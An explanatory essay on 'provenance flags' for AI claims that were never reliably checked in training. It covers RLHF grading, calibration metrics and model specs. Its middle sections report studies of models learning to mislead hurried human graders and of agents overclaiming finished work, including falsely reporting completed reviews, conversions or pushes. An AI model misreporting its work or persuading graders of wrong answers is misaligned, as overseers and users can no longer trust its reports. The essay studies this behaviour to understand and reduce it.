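# Should an AI assistant flag which specific claims its own overseers could not verify?

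## What it means for a claim to have been checked in training

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that produces text, which a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. In much of that training, the model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are far more reliable for some kinds of statement than for others. A program can test whether a sum is right, but no program can test whether a law failed for the reason the assistant gives. The trained assistant writes both kinds of statement with the same fluency and often the same confidence.

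One proposal for dealing with this is the provenance flag, a mark on a specific claim showing that claims of its type got no reliable check in training. Commercial assistants more commonly carry a blanket disclaimer, the same general warning under every answer. Little published work addresses provenance flags directly, so much of the argument about them draws on related research, such as work on how well models estimate their own confidence and how people react to warnings.

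Here, an overseer is a person, another model or a program that judges a model's answers in training. The grader is the overseer that scores a particular answer. A claim type is a class of statements that graders check in the same way, such as arithmetic results, dates, drug interactions or causal explanations.

### How an assistant learns from grades

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text from the words before it. The model is scored on how well it matches the text, and no grader checks any claim. If a thousand web pages repeat a false date, the model does better by predicting the false date. Much of what people write is accurate, so pretraining still gives the model a great deal of accurate knowledge, and a claim that no grader checked can be true.

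A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by showing it good answers and partly by scoring the answers it produces. In the best-known form of scoring, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Their time is expensive, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick, and use its predictions as scores. The assistant then learns from an estimate of human preference, and the people who compared the answers may have had only minutes for each pair and no training in the subject.

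In a 2025 post about an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), OpenAI said that it trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but it is weak evidence that the user checked the answer's claims.

Developers also use models to grade responses against written criteria, often a rubric. OpenAI does this to test how well its models follow its published rules of behaviour, though this test evaluates the models and does not train them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a grader model that receives the rules, the conversation and a short rubric for the case. It scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To test the grading, Guo and Wolfe wrote sample responses for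 each prompt, which people labelled as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the grader's verdicts. Where the two disagreed, they checked whether the error lay in the rubric, the grader's verdict or the human label.

A developer that did something similar for every claim type in training would have a verification record listing each type, the method used to grade it, and how often the grader was right. Without such a record, even the developer has only a rough idea of which claims its scores are reliable for.

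For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. A verifiable reward is a training score from a program that can test the answer. A unit test runs the model's code, a proof checker checks each step of a formal proof, and a simpler script compares a final number with the known result. Polished prose does not affect the score. These checks are narrow, though. A unit test covers only the cases its author thought of, and a proof checker cannot assess an essay on the causes of inflation.

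Whatever the method, the score often applies to an entire answer, so an answer can score well even when most of its claims were never checked. Suppose a grader looks up two of the twenty claims in an answer, finds both correct and gives the answer eight out of ten. The next adjustment to the model makes the whole answer more likely, including the eighteen claims the grader did not examine.

### Three conditions of a claim type

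A type of claim counts as reliably checked when graders judged the truth of many claims of that type and were nearly always right, with short arithmetic the clearest example.

Other claim types go to a grader who is often wrong, which is easy to overlook because the grader's overall record can look respectable. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 claims are true, and a grader accepts 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. The grader is right 84% of the time, but a grader who accepted every claim unread would be right 80% of the time. Of the 800 claims the first grader accepts, 80 are false, so the check raises the share of true claims only from 80% to 90%. A grader who accepted 98% of true claims and 2% of false ones would raise it to about 99.5%. A useful verification record would therefore need to include how often the grader accepts false claims, as well as overall accuracy.

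The weaker grader also gives the 80 false claims that pass the same reward as true ones, and these are the false claims that looked most convincing to it. Repeated training on such scores can make a model's errors more persuasive without making them rarer.

A type of claim goes unchecked in training when no grader judges whether claims of that type are true. This can happen because the material appeared in pretraining but not in any graded answer. Graders may also have scored answers full of such claims, but only for clarity, tone or balance. A developer who counts graded answers would miss this second case.

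There is no agreed accuracy at which a grader counts as reliable. An accuracy of 95% might be enough for the dates of football matches but much too low for drug doses. The three conditions also apply to types of claim, not to single statements. When an assistant multiplies two numbers in a letter, no program has ever scored that particular product, though programs have scored many like it. Calling the product reliably checked assumes that the skill carries over from test problems to other writing, which is plausible for short calculations but less so for a long one in a business plan.

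### One answer with four claims

Suppose someone who is preparing a school talk on alcohol asks an assistant for material and gets this answer:

> A 750 ml bottle of wine at 12% alcohol contains 90 ml of pure alcohol. National Prohibition took effect in the United States in January 1920. Drinking alcohol while taking diazepam, a sedative, can slow breathing dangerously. Prohibition failed mainly because Congress paid for too few agents to enforce it.

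A program could have checked claims like the one about the bottle by multiplying 750 by 0.12 and comparing the result with the stated 90. The only error-prone step is picking the right number out of the sentence.

A grader needs a reference work and some care to check the date Prohibition took effect. The states ratified the amendment in January 1919, and it took effect a year later, so a hurried grader who found the ratification date first might mark the correct answer wrong. A grader with a good source and enough time will seldom misjudge dates of this kind.

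How well the diazepam claim was checked depends greatly on who graded it. A pharmacist, or a model with access to a current interaction database, could judge it well. A rater without medical training would have to go by how plausible and responsible it sounds, and a false warning about a harmless combination can sound just as responsible as a true one.

None of the methods so far can check the explanation of why Prohibition failed. A grader could look up the enforcement budget and count the agents, but there is no answer key for whether too few agents were the *main* cause, because that depends on what would have happened with more of them. A rubric that rewards an answer for mentioning rival explanations, such as public demand for drink or corrupt local police, would improve the essay but would not establish which explanation is right.

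Suppose a developer used programs to check arithmetic and had graders look up dates. Raters with no medical training scored the answers about drugs, and the developer had historical explanations scored only for clarity. The table uses invented percentages to show what a reader of the same answer would see under three annotation schemes.

| Claim | Percentage | Citation | Provenance flag |
|---|---|---|---|
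| The bottle contains 90 ml of alcohol | 99% | None; the reader can redo the sum | None |
| Prohibition took effect in January 1920 | 98% | A national archive's page on the amendment | None |
| Alcohol with diazepam can slow breathing dangerously | 97% | The official label of the drug | Graders of drug-interaction claims were often wrong |
| Prohibition failed mainly for lack of agents | 80% | A historian's book that argues this | No grader checked explanations of this kind |

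With a blanket disclaimer, the answer would have no marks on individual claims, only a closing line such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The same line would appear under a cake recipe, and it doesn't help the reader decide which of the four sentences to look up.

A percentage estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that turn out to be true. For example, about 80% of the claims marked 80% should be true. The assistant can also use confidence to decide what to leave out. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, so a threshold of 90% would remove the last sentence of the answer.

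A citation points to evidence outside the model that the reader can inspect. Its usefulness depends on how reliable the source is and how well it supports the claim.

The provenance flag concerns the model's training history, so a claim can be flagged even when the model is confident in it. The claim in the diazepam row, for example, has both a stated probability of 97% and a flag, and these can both be accurate. The claim is true, and the model may have learned it from thousands of medical pages in pretraining. The flag means that the developer's grading offers no independent support for claims of this type. A missing flag doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct, because a model can still get a date wrong after graders have reliably checked many other dates.

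### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. The current version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

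A new part of the Spec, on context, comes closer to the idea of provenance. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should keep what a user said apart from what the model inferred, and it should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. Those rules cover where information came from within a user's conversations, files and stored memories. Neither Cornelißen nor Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions any rule about how a claim was checked in training.

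An earlier version of the Model Spec, from October 2025, shows in detail how OpenAI has turned the value into instructions. It asked the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and to be more explicit as the doubt or the possible harm grows (OpenAI, 2025). This rule was a guideline, the weakest of the document's five levels of authority, and the context of a conversation could override it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged the new Spec similar to "the old Model Spec" in philosophy and practice. However, that old version may be later than October 2025, and OpenAI has dropped much of its style guidance, so the 2025 wording is evidence of the company's approach more than of its present rules.

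OpenAI listed five causes of uncertainty: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intentions, inherently open questions, and predictions. It did not list weak checking in training. It also discouraged percentages unless a user or developer asked for them, and preferred phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". If a significant part of a response was in doubt, the assistant could put a qualifier next to that part or at the end. A provenance flag could go in the same places, but it would depend on how graders treated that type of claim, whereas the qualifier was to depend on the assistant's doubt.

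Two details of the 2025 text come closer to addressing what was checked in training. First, it suggests phrases for cases where the source of the doubt matters, such as "If my calculations are correct" and "If my sources are correct", which show the reader which step to check. Second, it gives two examples about MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a program computes from a piece of text and that a person cannot guess. The assistant may answer from memory for "hello", whose hash appears in many programming tutorials, but for "gremlin" it should send the user to a proper tool. OpenAI thus expected its model to distinguish material it had probably memorised from material it had not, which depends on what pretraining contained rather than on what graders checked.

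OpenAI's general honesty rule of 2025 arguably already covered provenance flags. OpenAI wanted the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Many users would be surprised to learn that nobody competent had ever graded the assistant's statements on drug interactions. But the assistant can disclose this only if it has the information, and OpenAI's text doesn't say how it would get it. The same document ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, so a flag that reads as a hedge would lower the ranking of a correct answer.

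The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 makes a similar point in more general terms. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. The constitution's list of the marks of a good professional includes honesty about what one did and did not do and about how sure one is of one's conclusions. These passages do not include a request to mark claims according to how they were checked in training.

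Constantin reports that OpenAI conceded its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe tested models against an earlier version of the Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, so a bias toward answers like its own may have helped it. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases occur in real use.

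None of these percentages measures honesty about uncertainty separately. Guo and Wolfe's more detailed comparison is by top-level section of the Spec, and each section combines many rules. GPT-5 Thinking led GPT-4o by at least ten points in almost all of these sections. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points of the Spec, fewer than three each on average, so even a separate score for one point about uncertainty would be based on only a few conversations.

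## The case for flagging claims that were never reliably checked

The argument for provenance flags starts from how grading works and ends with what an honest speaker owes a listener. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that graders approve.
2. When graders cannot tell whether a claim is true, their approval depends on how convincing the answer is.
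3. Training therefore removes fewer errors from the claim types that graders cannot check, and the remaining errors sound as confident as the true claims around them.
4. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which of its claims belong to those types.
5. The developer can tell, because it chose the graders and can measure how often they are right.
6. Honesty requires passing on what a listener would want to know before relying on a claim, so the developer should have its assistant flag claims of those types.

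Training favours approved answers by design. Whether graders who cannot check a claim end up rewarding persuasion is an empirical question, and the best-known experiment on it seems less convincing now than it once did.

### What graders reward when they cannot check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that uses human preferences. They measured how well people could judge the models' output before and after this training. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers could reliably check the story answers against those of readers who had no time limit, and the programs against a full set of unit tests.

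The training scores came from weaker judges. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming problems, a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest unit tests. The researchers chose this standard because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

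Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option of running them. Nobody told either group which outputs came from the trained model.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
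|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more believable invented evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on those programs and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues scored the model against the answer key during training, correctness rose and people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often.

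A later attempt to reproduce part of this failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models for the story questions were never given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained was given such a short excerpt that it could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. They reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave the full story to both the model and its grader. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would achieve, to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, but they found that the software had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

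*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the story to imitate real graders, who do not have time to check every answer against a long text.

The dispute leaves mixed evidence for flags. The rerun supports the idea that a grader's access to the truth matters, since accuracy rose once the grader could read the story. When Chandna and colleagues took the full story away again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Without new human judges, it is unclear whether the arguments became more persuasive. The model in that run was also missing most of the story, so it may have failed to learn because it lacked information itself. The 2024 percentages are therefore poor evidence of how large the effect is in commercial training.

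Chandna and colleagues do accept the general risk and note that it has already appeared in production systems that learned from user feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a mechanism for one form of it. If people tend to prefer answers that share their premises, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and further training makes the assistant more likely to agree with them, even when the premises are false.

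### Unfinished work with a finished tone

More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and then report on what they did. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that they often oversold incomplete work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

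In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to asynchronous operation, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the model said in its report that it had deliberately kept the old functions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not. Greenblatt repeatedly found that the models answered direct questions accurately but almost never volunteered that they might have done a job badly.

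Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. The evidence for the behaviour comes mostly from one person's experience, and Greenblatt acknowledges its limits. The tasks in that experience were harder and less closely supervised than ordinary use, which probably made the problem more common and more visible. It was also often unclear whether a failure came from bad incentives or lack of ability.

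Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce the problem within a year on comparably demanding tasks, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually eliminate it. But Greenblatt thought it would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and where checking the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. If so, the problem will last longest in the claims that most need a flag.

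Five months later, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured the pattern in newer models. Across 1,140 runs, they asked 12 models to review collections of files and compared each report with a log of what the model had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the model left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading, usually because the model claimed a complete review and otherwise because it did not mention the unread files.

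The files contained planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that had opened every file. Runs that disclosed the gap missed the most, at 77%, but anyone reading those reports knew that some of the material was unread. A provenance flag would offer the same limited help, alerting readers to a weakness without fixing it.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders reward a convincing report whether or not the model did the work it describes. They did not test this, but they point out that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. These claims were easy to check, because a log shows whether a model opened a file, but even this type of claim can go unchecked if the grader reads only the report.

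Well-checked claims can also lead readers to trust unchecked claims beside them. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's changes passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done". But it had pushed the changes to the wrong branch, so they never reached the pull request (a proposal to merge code) it was supposed to update. Overstated success like this made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

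Research write-ups show a similar gap between a number and its explanation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. The benchmark was a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the benchmark's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described at length mechanisms that had little effect.

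Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the research such a model produces. Their evidence comes from a single task, and they leave open whether the models were cheating or confused. Still, a program can confirm a benchmark score in seconds, but it takes an expert and more experiments to find out whether the new mechanism produced that score.

These studies all concern models' reports on their own work. None measured whether errors are more common in unchecked claims about history or medicine, so extending the finding to ordinary answers is an inference. Tasks that are hard to check also tend to be hard to do, so errors would be more common there even with perfect grading. Knowing which cause is responsible doesn't help a reader, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because a model may be able to detect difficulty and lower its stated confidence without any record of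 how graders treated that type of claim.

### Does honesty carry over?

Weak grading would matter less if a model that learned honesty on checkable questions stayed honest on questions that people couldn't check. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether this happens and proposed experiments to test it. For example, researchers might train a model on checked answers about what a passage says and then ask it unchecked questions about the passage's tone.

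The model may have learned to report what it takes to be true, or it may have learned to write what a grader will accept. Both habits produce the same answers on questions that graders can check, so the scores cannot show which one the model learned. Smyth and colleagues raise the same possibility for work reports. If models in training always did the work they reported, their scores would not distinguish doing the work from claiming it. Christiano hoped that graders could narrow the options with consistency checks, such as comparing a model's answers to related questions, until telling the truth became the easiest way to pass.

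One piece of evidence from deployed models is discouraging. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. No one knows how these models would have behaved without the earlier work, so this is not a controlled comparison. Researchers have tested more directly whether truthfulness generalises.

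While it remains uncertain how far an assistant's honesty carries over from types of claims that were checked to types that were not, a claim of an unchecked type has less evidence behind it. Flags let readers know that this evidence is missing, which is useful even if honesty turns out to carry over well.

### What the developer knows and the reader does not

The wording of the answer about alcohol doesn't show which of its claims a grader could have checked. Even people whose job is to look for errors have trouble spotting them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the freelancers judging the story questions were more likely after the model's training to mark a wrong argument as correct with complete confidence.

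A developer is better placed to measure how often its graders are wrong. It can give experts a sample of claims that the graders have already judged, allow them more time, and count the disagreements. Wen and colleagues did something close to this when they compared three-minute verdicts with an answer key from untimed readers. A verification record should include figures like the share of wrong outputs that the hurried judges accepted.

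Some claim types have no answer key, so the developer cannot say how often its graders were wrong about them. But it knows that it has no measurement, which is enough to justify flagging claims of this type as not reliably checked. The greater danger is that a developer wrongly believes its graders were reliable. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's output can be persuaded by it like anyone else. A developer persuaded in this way would leave the flag off the claims that need it most.

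### Negligent falsehoods

Even if the developer knows something useful, keeping quiet about it is not necessarily dishonest. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed a relevant standard based on what an AI system states, because it is hard to establish what it believes or intends. They asked that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system should have been able to recognise this.

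An unflagged claim of an unchecked type does not necessarily fit that definition. The warning about diazepam was very likely true, even though its graders were weak. The explanation of why Prohibition failed comes closer to fitting. If one in five such explanations is wrong, and the assistant states them as flatly as it states a sum, many people would find the risk unacceptable in material for a school talk.

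The second half of the definition is harder to satisfy. A model that never received the developer's records may have been unable to tell how weak the grading was, though it might have had other reasons to doubt it. Any negligence would then lie mainly with the developer, who had the records or could have compiled them, and did not pass on the information.

A better objection to leaving a claim unflagged is that it can mislead the reader about whether the claim was checked. A surveyor who certifies a roof without going into the attic misleads the buyer even if the roof is sound, because the buyer assumes that someone looked. An assistant's plain statement less clearly implies a check. It misleads only readers who assume there was one, such as those who think the developer had pharmacists test answers about drugs. The duty to flag is therefore strongest where the developer has encouraged that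 assumption, for instance by advertising its medical testing, or where reliably checked claims make the rest of an answer look equally solid.

### If almost nothing was checked, what is left to flag?

Almost every sentence an assistant writes is new, so no grader has seen it. A rule to flag unchecked claims, taken literally, would flag almost everything and so amount to a blanket disclaimer.

Because the flag applies to types of claim, thousands of well-graded sums count in favour of the next one, but only as far as claims within a type resemble one another. As an invented example, suppose graders judged 9,000 famous dates with 99% accuracy and 1,000 obscure ones with 60% accuracy. Their overall accuracy would be 95.1%, and the developer might well class dates as reliably checked. An obscure date in a family history would then appear without a flag, although the graders did little better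 than chance on dates like it. Splitting dates into two types would solve this case, but the developer has to know where to split them, and narrower types contain fewer graded examples.

The reply also works better when only some of an answer's claims would be flagged. In the answer about alcohol, two of the four claims carry a flag, so the flags help a reader decide what to look up. A history essay consists largely of explanations and judgements, so nearly every sentence would carry the same flag, and one note at the top would tell the reader just as much.

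The reply also assumes that grading a model on some dates makes it more accurate on new dates. But if grading dates improved the model's historical explanations just as much, flagging the explanations would be pointless. Provenance flags are informative only if good grading of one type of claim improves other claims of that type much more than it improves the rest of what the model writes.

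## The case for stating a calibrated probability and nothing more

If good grading improves checkable claims more than uncheckable ones, the uncheckable ones will be wrong more often. A well-calibrated model would then give them lower probabilities, and the reader would need only the probability. How graders treated a type of claim is only one influence on its accuracy, along with how often the fact appeared in pretraining and how hard the question is. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use a 30% forecast of rain without knowing which instruments went into it.

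A reader also needs a probability to decide whether to look up a claim. Suppose a lookup always catches an error, and a mistake would be L times as bad as the effort of looking the claim up. If the claim has probability p of being true, the reader should look it up whenever (1 − p) × L is greater than 1. In the answer about alcohol, the diazepam warning had a probability of 97%, so if L is 100, the expected loss is 3. The explanation of why Prohibition failed had a probability of 80%, so if L is 10 for a school talk, the expected loss is 2. The reader should look up both claims, and a flag on either would not change the calculation.

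Adding a flag to a calibrated probability might mislead the reader. If an assistant's stated 80% confidence already allows for weak grading, a reader who also sees a flag may discount the claim twice.

Work on confidence in language models rarely mentions provenance flags, but it often treats a calibrated probability as enough to act on. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that software could use that probability to send hard questions to a stronger model, ask a person to review an answer, or withhold the answer.

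### Calibration and scoring rules

Write $c$ for the confidence that a model states in a claim, and let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Calibration, as described earlier, then means that for every value $p$,

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

Few claims share exactly the same number, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with larger bins counting for more:

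$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$. Within that bin, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of claims that are true and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average stated confidence. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, though the result can change with the choice of bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and truth, and lower is better:

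$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Its main attraction is that a model cannot expect to improve its score by misstating what it believes. Suppose the model believes that a claim has probability $q$ of being true and states $c$. Its expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, and the term before it is smallest when $c = q$. So if a developer rewards the model with 1 minus the penalty, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true belief. If it believes a claim is 80% likely to be true, its expected penalty is 0.16 for stating 80%, 0.20 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

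Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The unsquared distance between $c$ and $y$ lacks this property. Its expected penalty is $q + c(1-2q)$, which falls as $c$ rises whenever $q$ is above one half, so a model that was 60% sure would do best by stating 100%.

An invented example shows what scores well on these measures. Three assistants make the same 100 claims. Fifty are dates, of which 45 are true, and 50 are historical explanations, of which 30 are true. Assistant A states 90% for every date and 60% for every explanation. Assistant B states 75% for everything, and Assistant C states 95% for everything. The last column gives a measure of ranking, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

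| Assistant | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% for dates, 60% for explanations | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| B: 75% for everything | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| C: 95% for everything | 0.20 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

Assistant A's percentages are already right for each type of claim, so flagging the explanations would add nothing. Assistant B is just as well calibrated by the definition above, but it gives every claim the same 75%, so a reader would learn a good deal from a flag. The argument against flags therefore requires probabilities that are calibrated within each type of claim, as Assistant A's are, and not only on average.

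If the model's stated probability were the true probability given everything it could use, including the type of claim, then among claims marked 80%, the dates and the explanations would each be true 80% of the time. A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not establish that a real model's probabilities have this property.

Models are also hard to compare on these scores, because a model can improve both just by answering more questions correctly. If two models state 100% for everything, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30 even though they express confidence identically. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models after controlling for accuracy and found that the model that had looked better calibrated was often worse.

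### Getting a number from a language model

The oldest way to get a confidence score is from the model's own output probabilities. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, so software can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. This average measures how likely the model was to produce that wording given the preceding text, which depends only partly on whether the answer is true.

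Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the prompt before them. Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.568 when the prompt was a bare question, and 0.757 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated percentages for the same answers scored 0.702, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. Developers of commercial models often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities.

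Asking the model is simpler. It can state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, or someone can show it the finished answer and ask how likely that answer is to be correct. Someone can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared all three in September 2026, using 100 trivia questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They dropped one question whose official answer was disputed.

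| Source of the confidence | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | ECE, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Sonnet 5 | ECE, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Percentage stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Ranking the answers by agreement across repeated samples worked worst, because a model that has learned something false tends to repeat it. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three further answers repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of Sonnet 5's eight errors. Repeated sampling can catch a guess that changes from one attempt to the next, but not an error the model makes every time.

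The stated percentages did much better, but they changed with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. The number shifted by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The phrasing alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, so an interface that highlighted claims below 80% would have highlighted different ones. Larger models tend to be less sensitive to wording, according to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).

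These were short answers to trivia questions that both models mostly got right, and fewer than ten errors per model is too few for precise estimates. Meyer and colleagues also tried something closer to an ordinary assistant's answer. They had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a percentage for each claim. Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia, and the researchers reviewed every claim it marked as contradicted. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the five contradicted ones. The difference is in the right direction, but a reader who saw 83% beside a false statement would probably not look it up.

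### Different tasks, different calibration

Frontier models can be about as well calibrated as a careful person on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from famous books, and details that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and the one human volunteer had 0.105. The volunteer had a minute per question and access to the internet. Five of the models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer Google models, had the worst score, 0.367.

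The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested how well models tell real portraits from artificial ones. Most of the June 2026 models were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points.

Sánchez (2026) found in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* that, on questions about a set of invented financial documents, the same model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time.

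Sánchez's figures depend partly on the marking program, which rejected some correct answers because a date or sum of money was in an unexpected format. In a harder version of the test, with the relevant documents hidden among many others, 72% of the answers marked wrong came with a stated probability of at least 80%. A provisional re-marking reduced that share to about half.

Meyer and colleagues had a similar problem with their trivia questions. The answer key marked some confident right answers wrong, which made the two models look more overconfident than they were. Correcting the key raised their measured accuracy from 86% and 88% to 91% and 92% and removed much of the apparent overconfidence.

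### Reading confidence from inside the model

A trained probe estimates the probability that a model's answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than from what the model says. To build one, researchers collect activations for many questions, note which answers were right, and fit a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability. Usually, the formula multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

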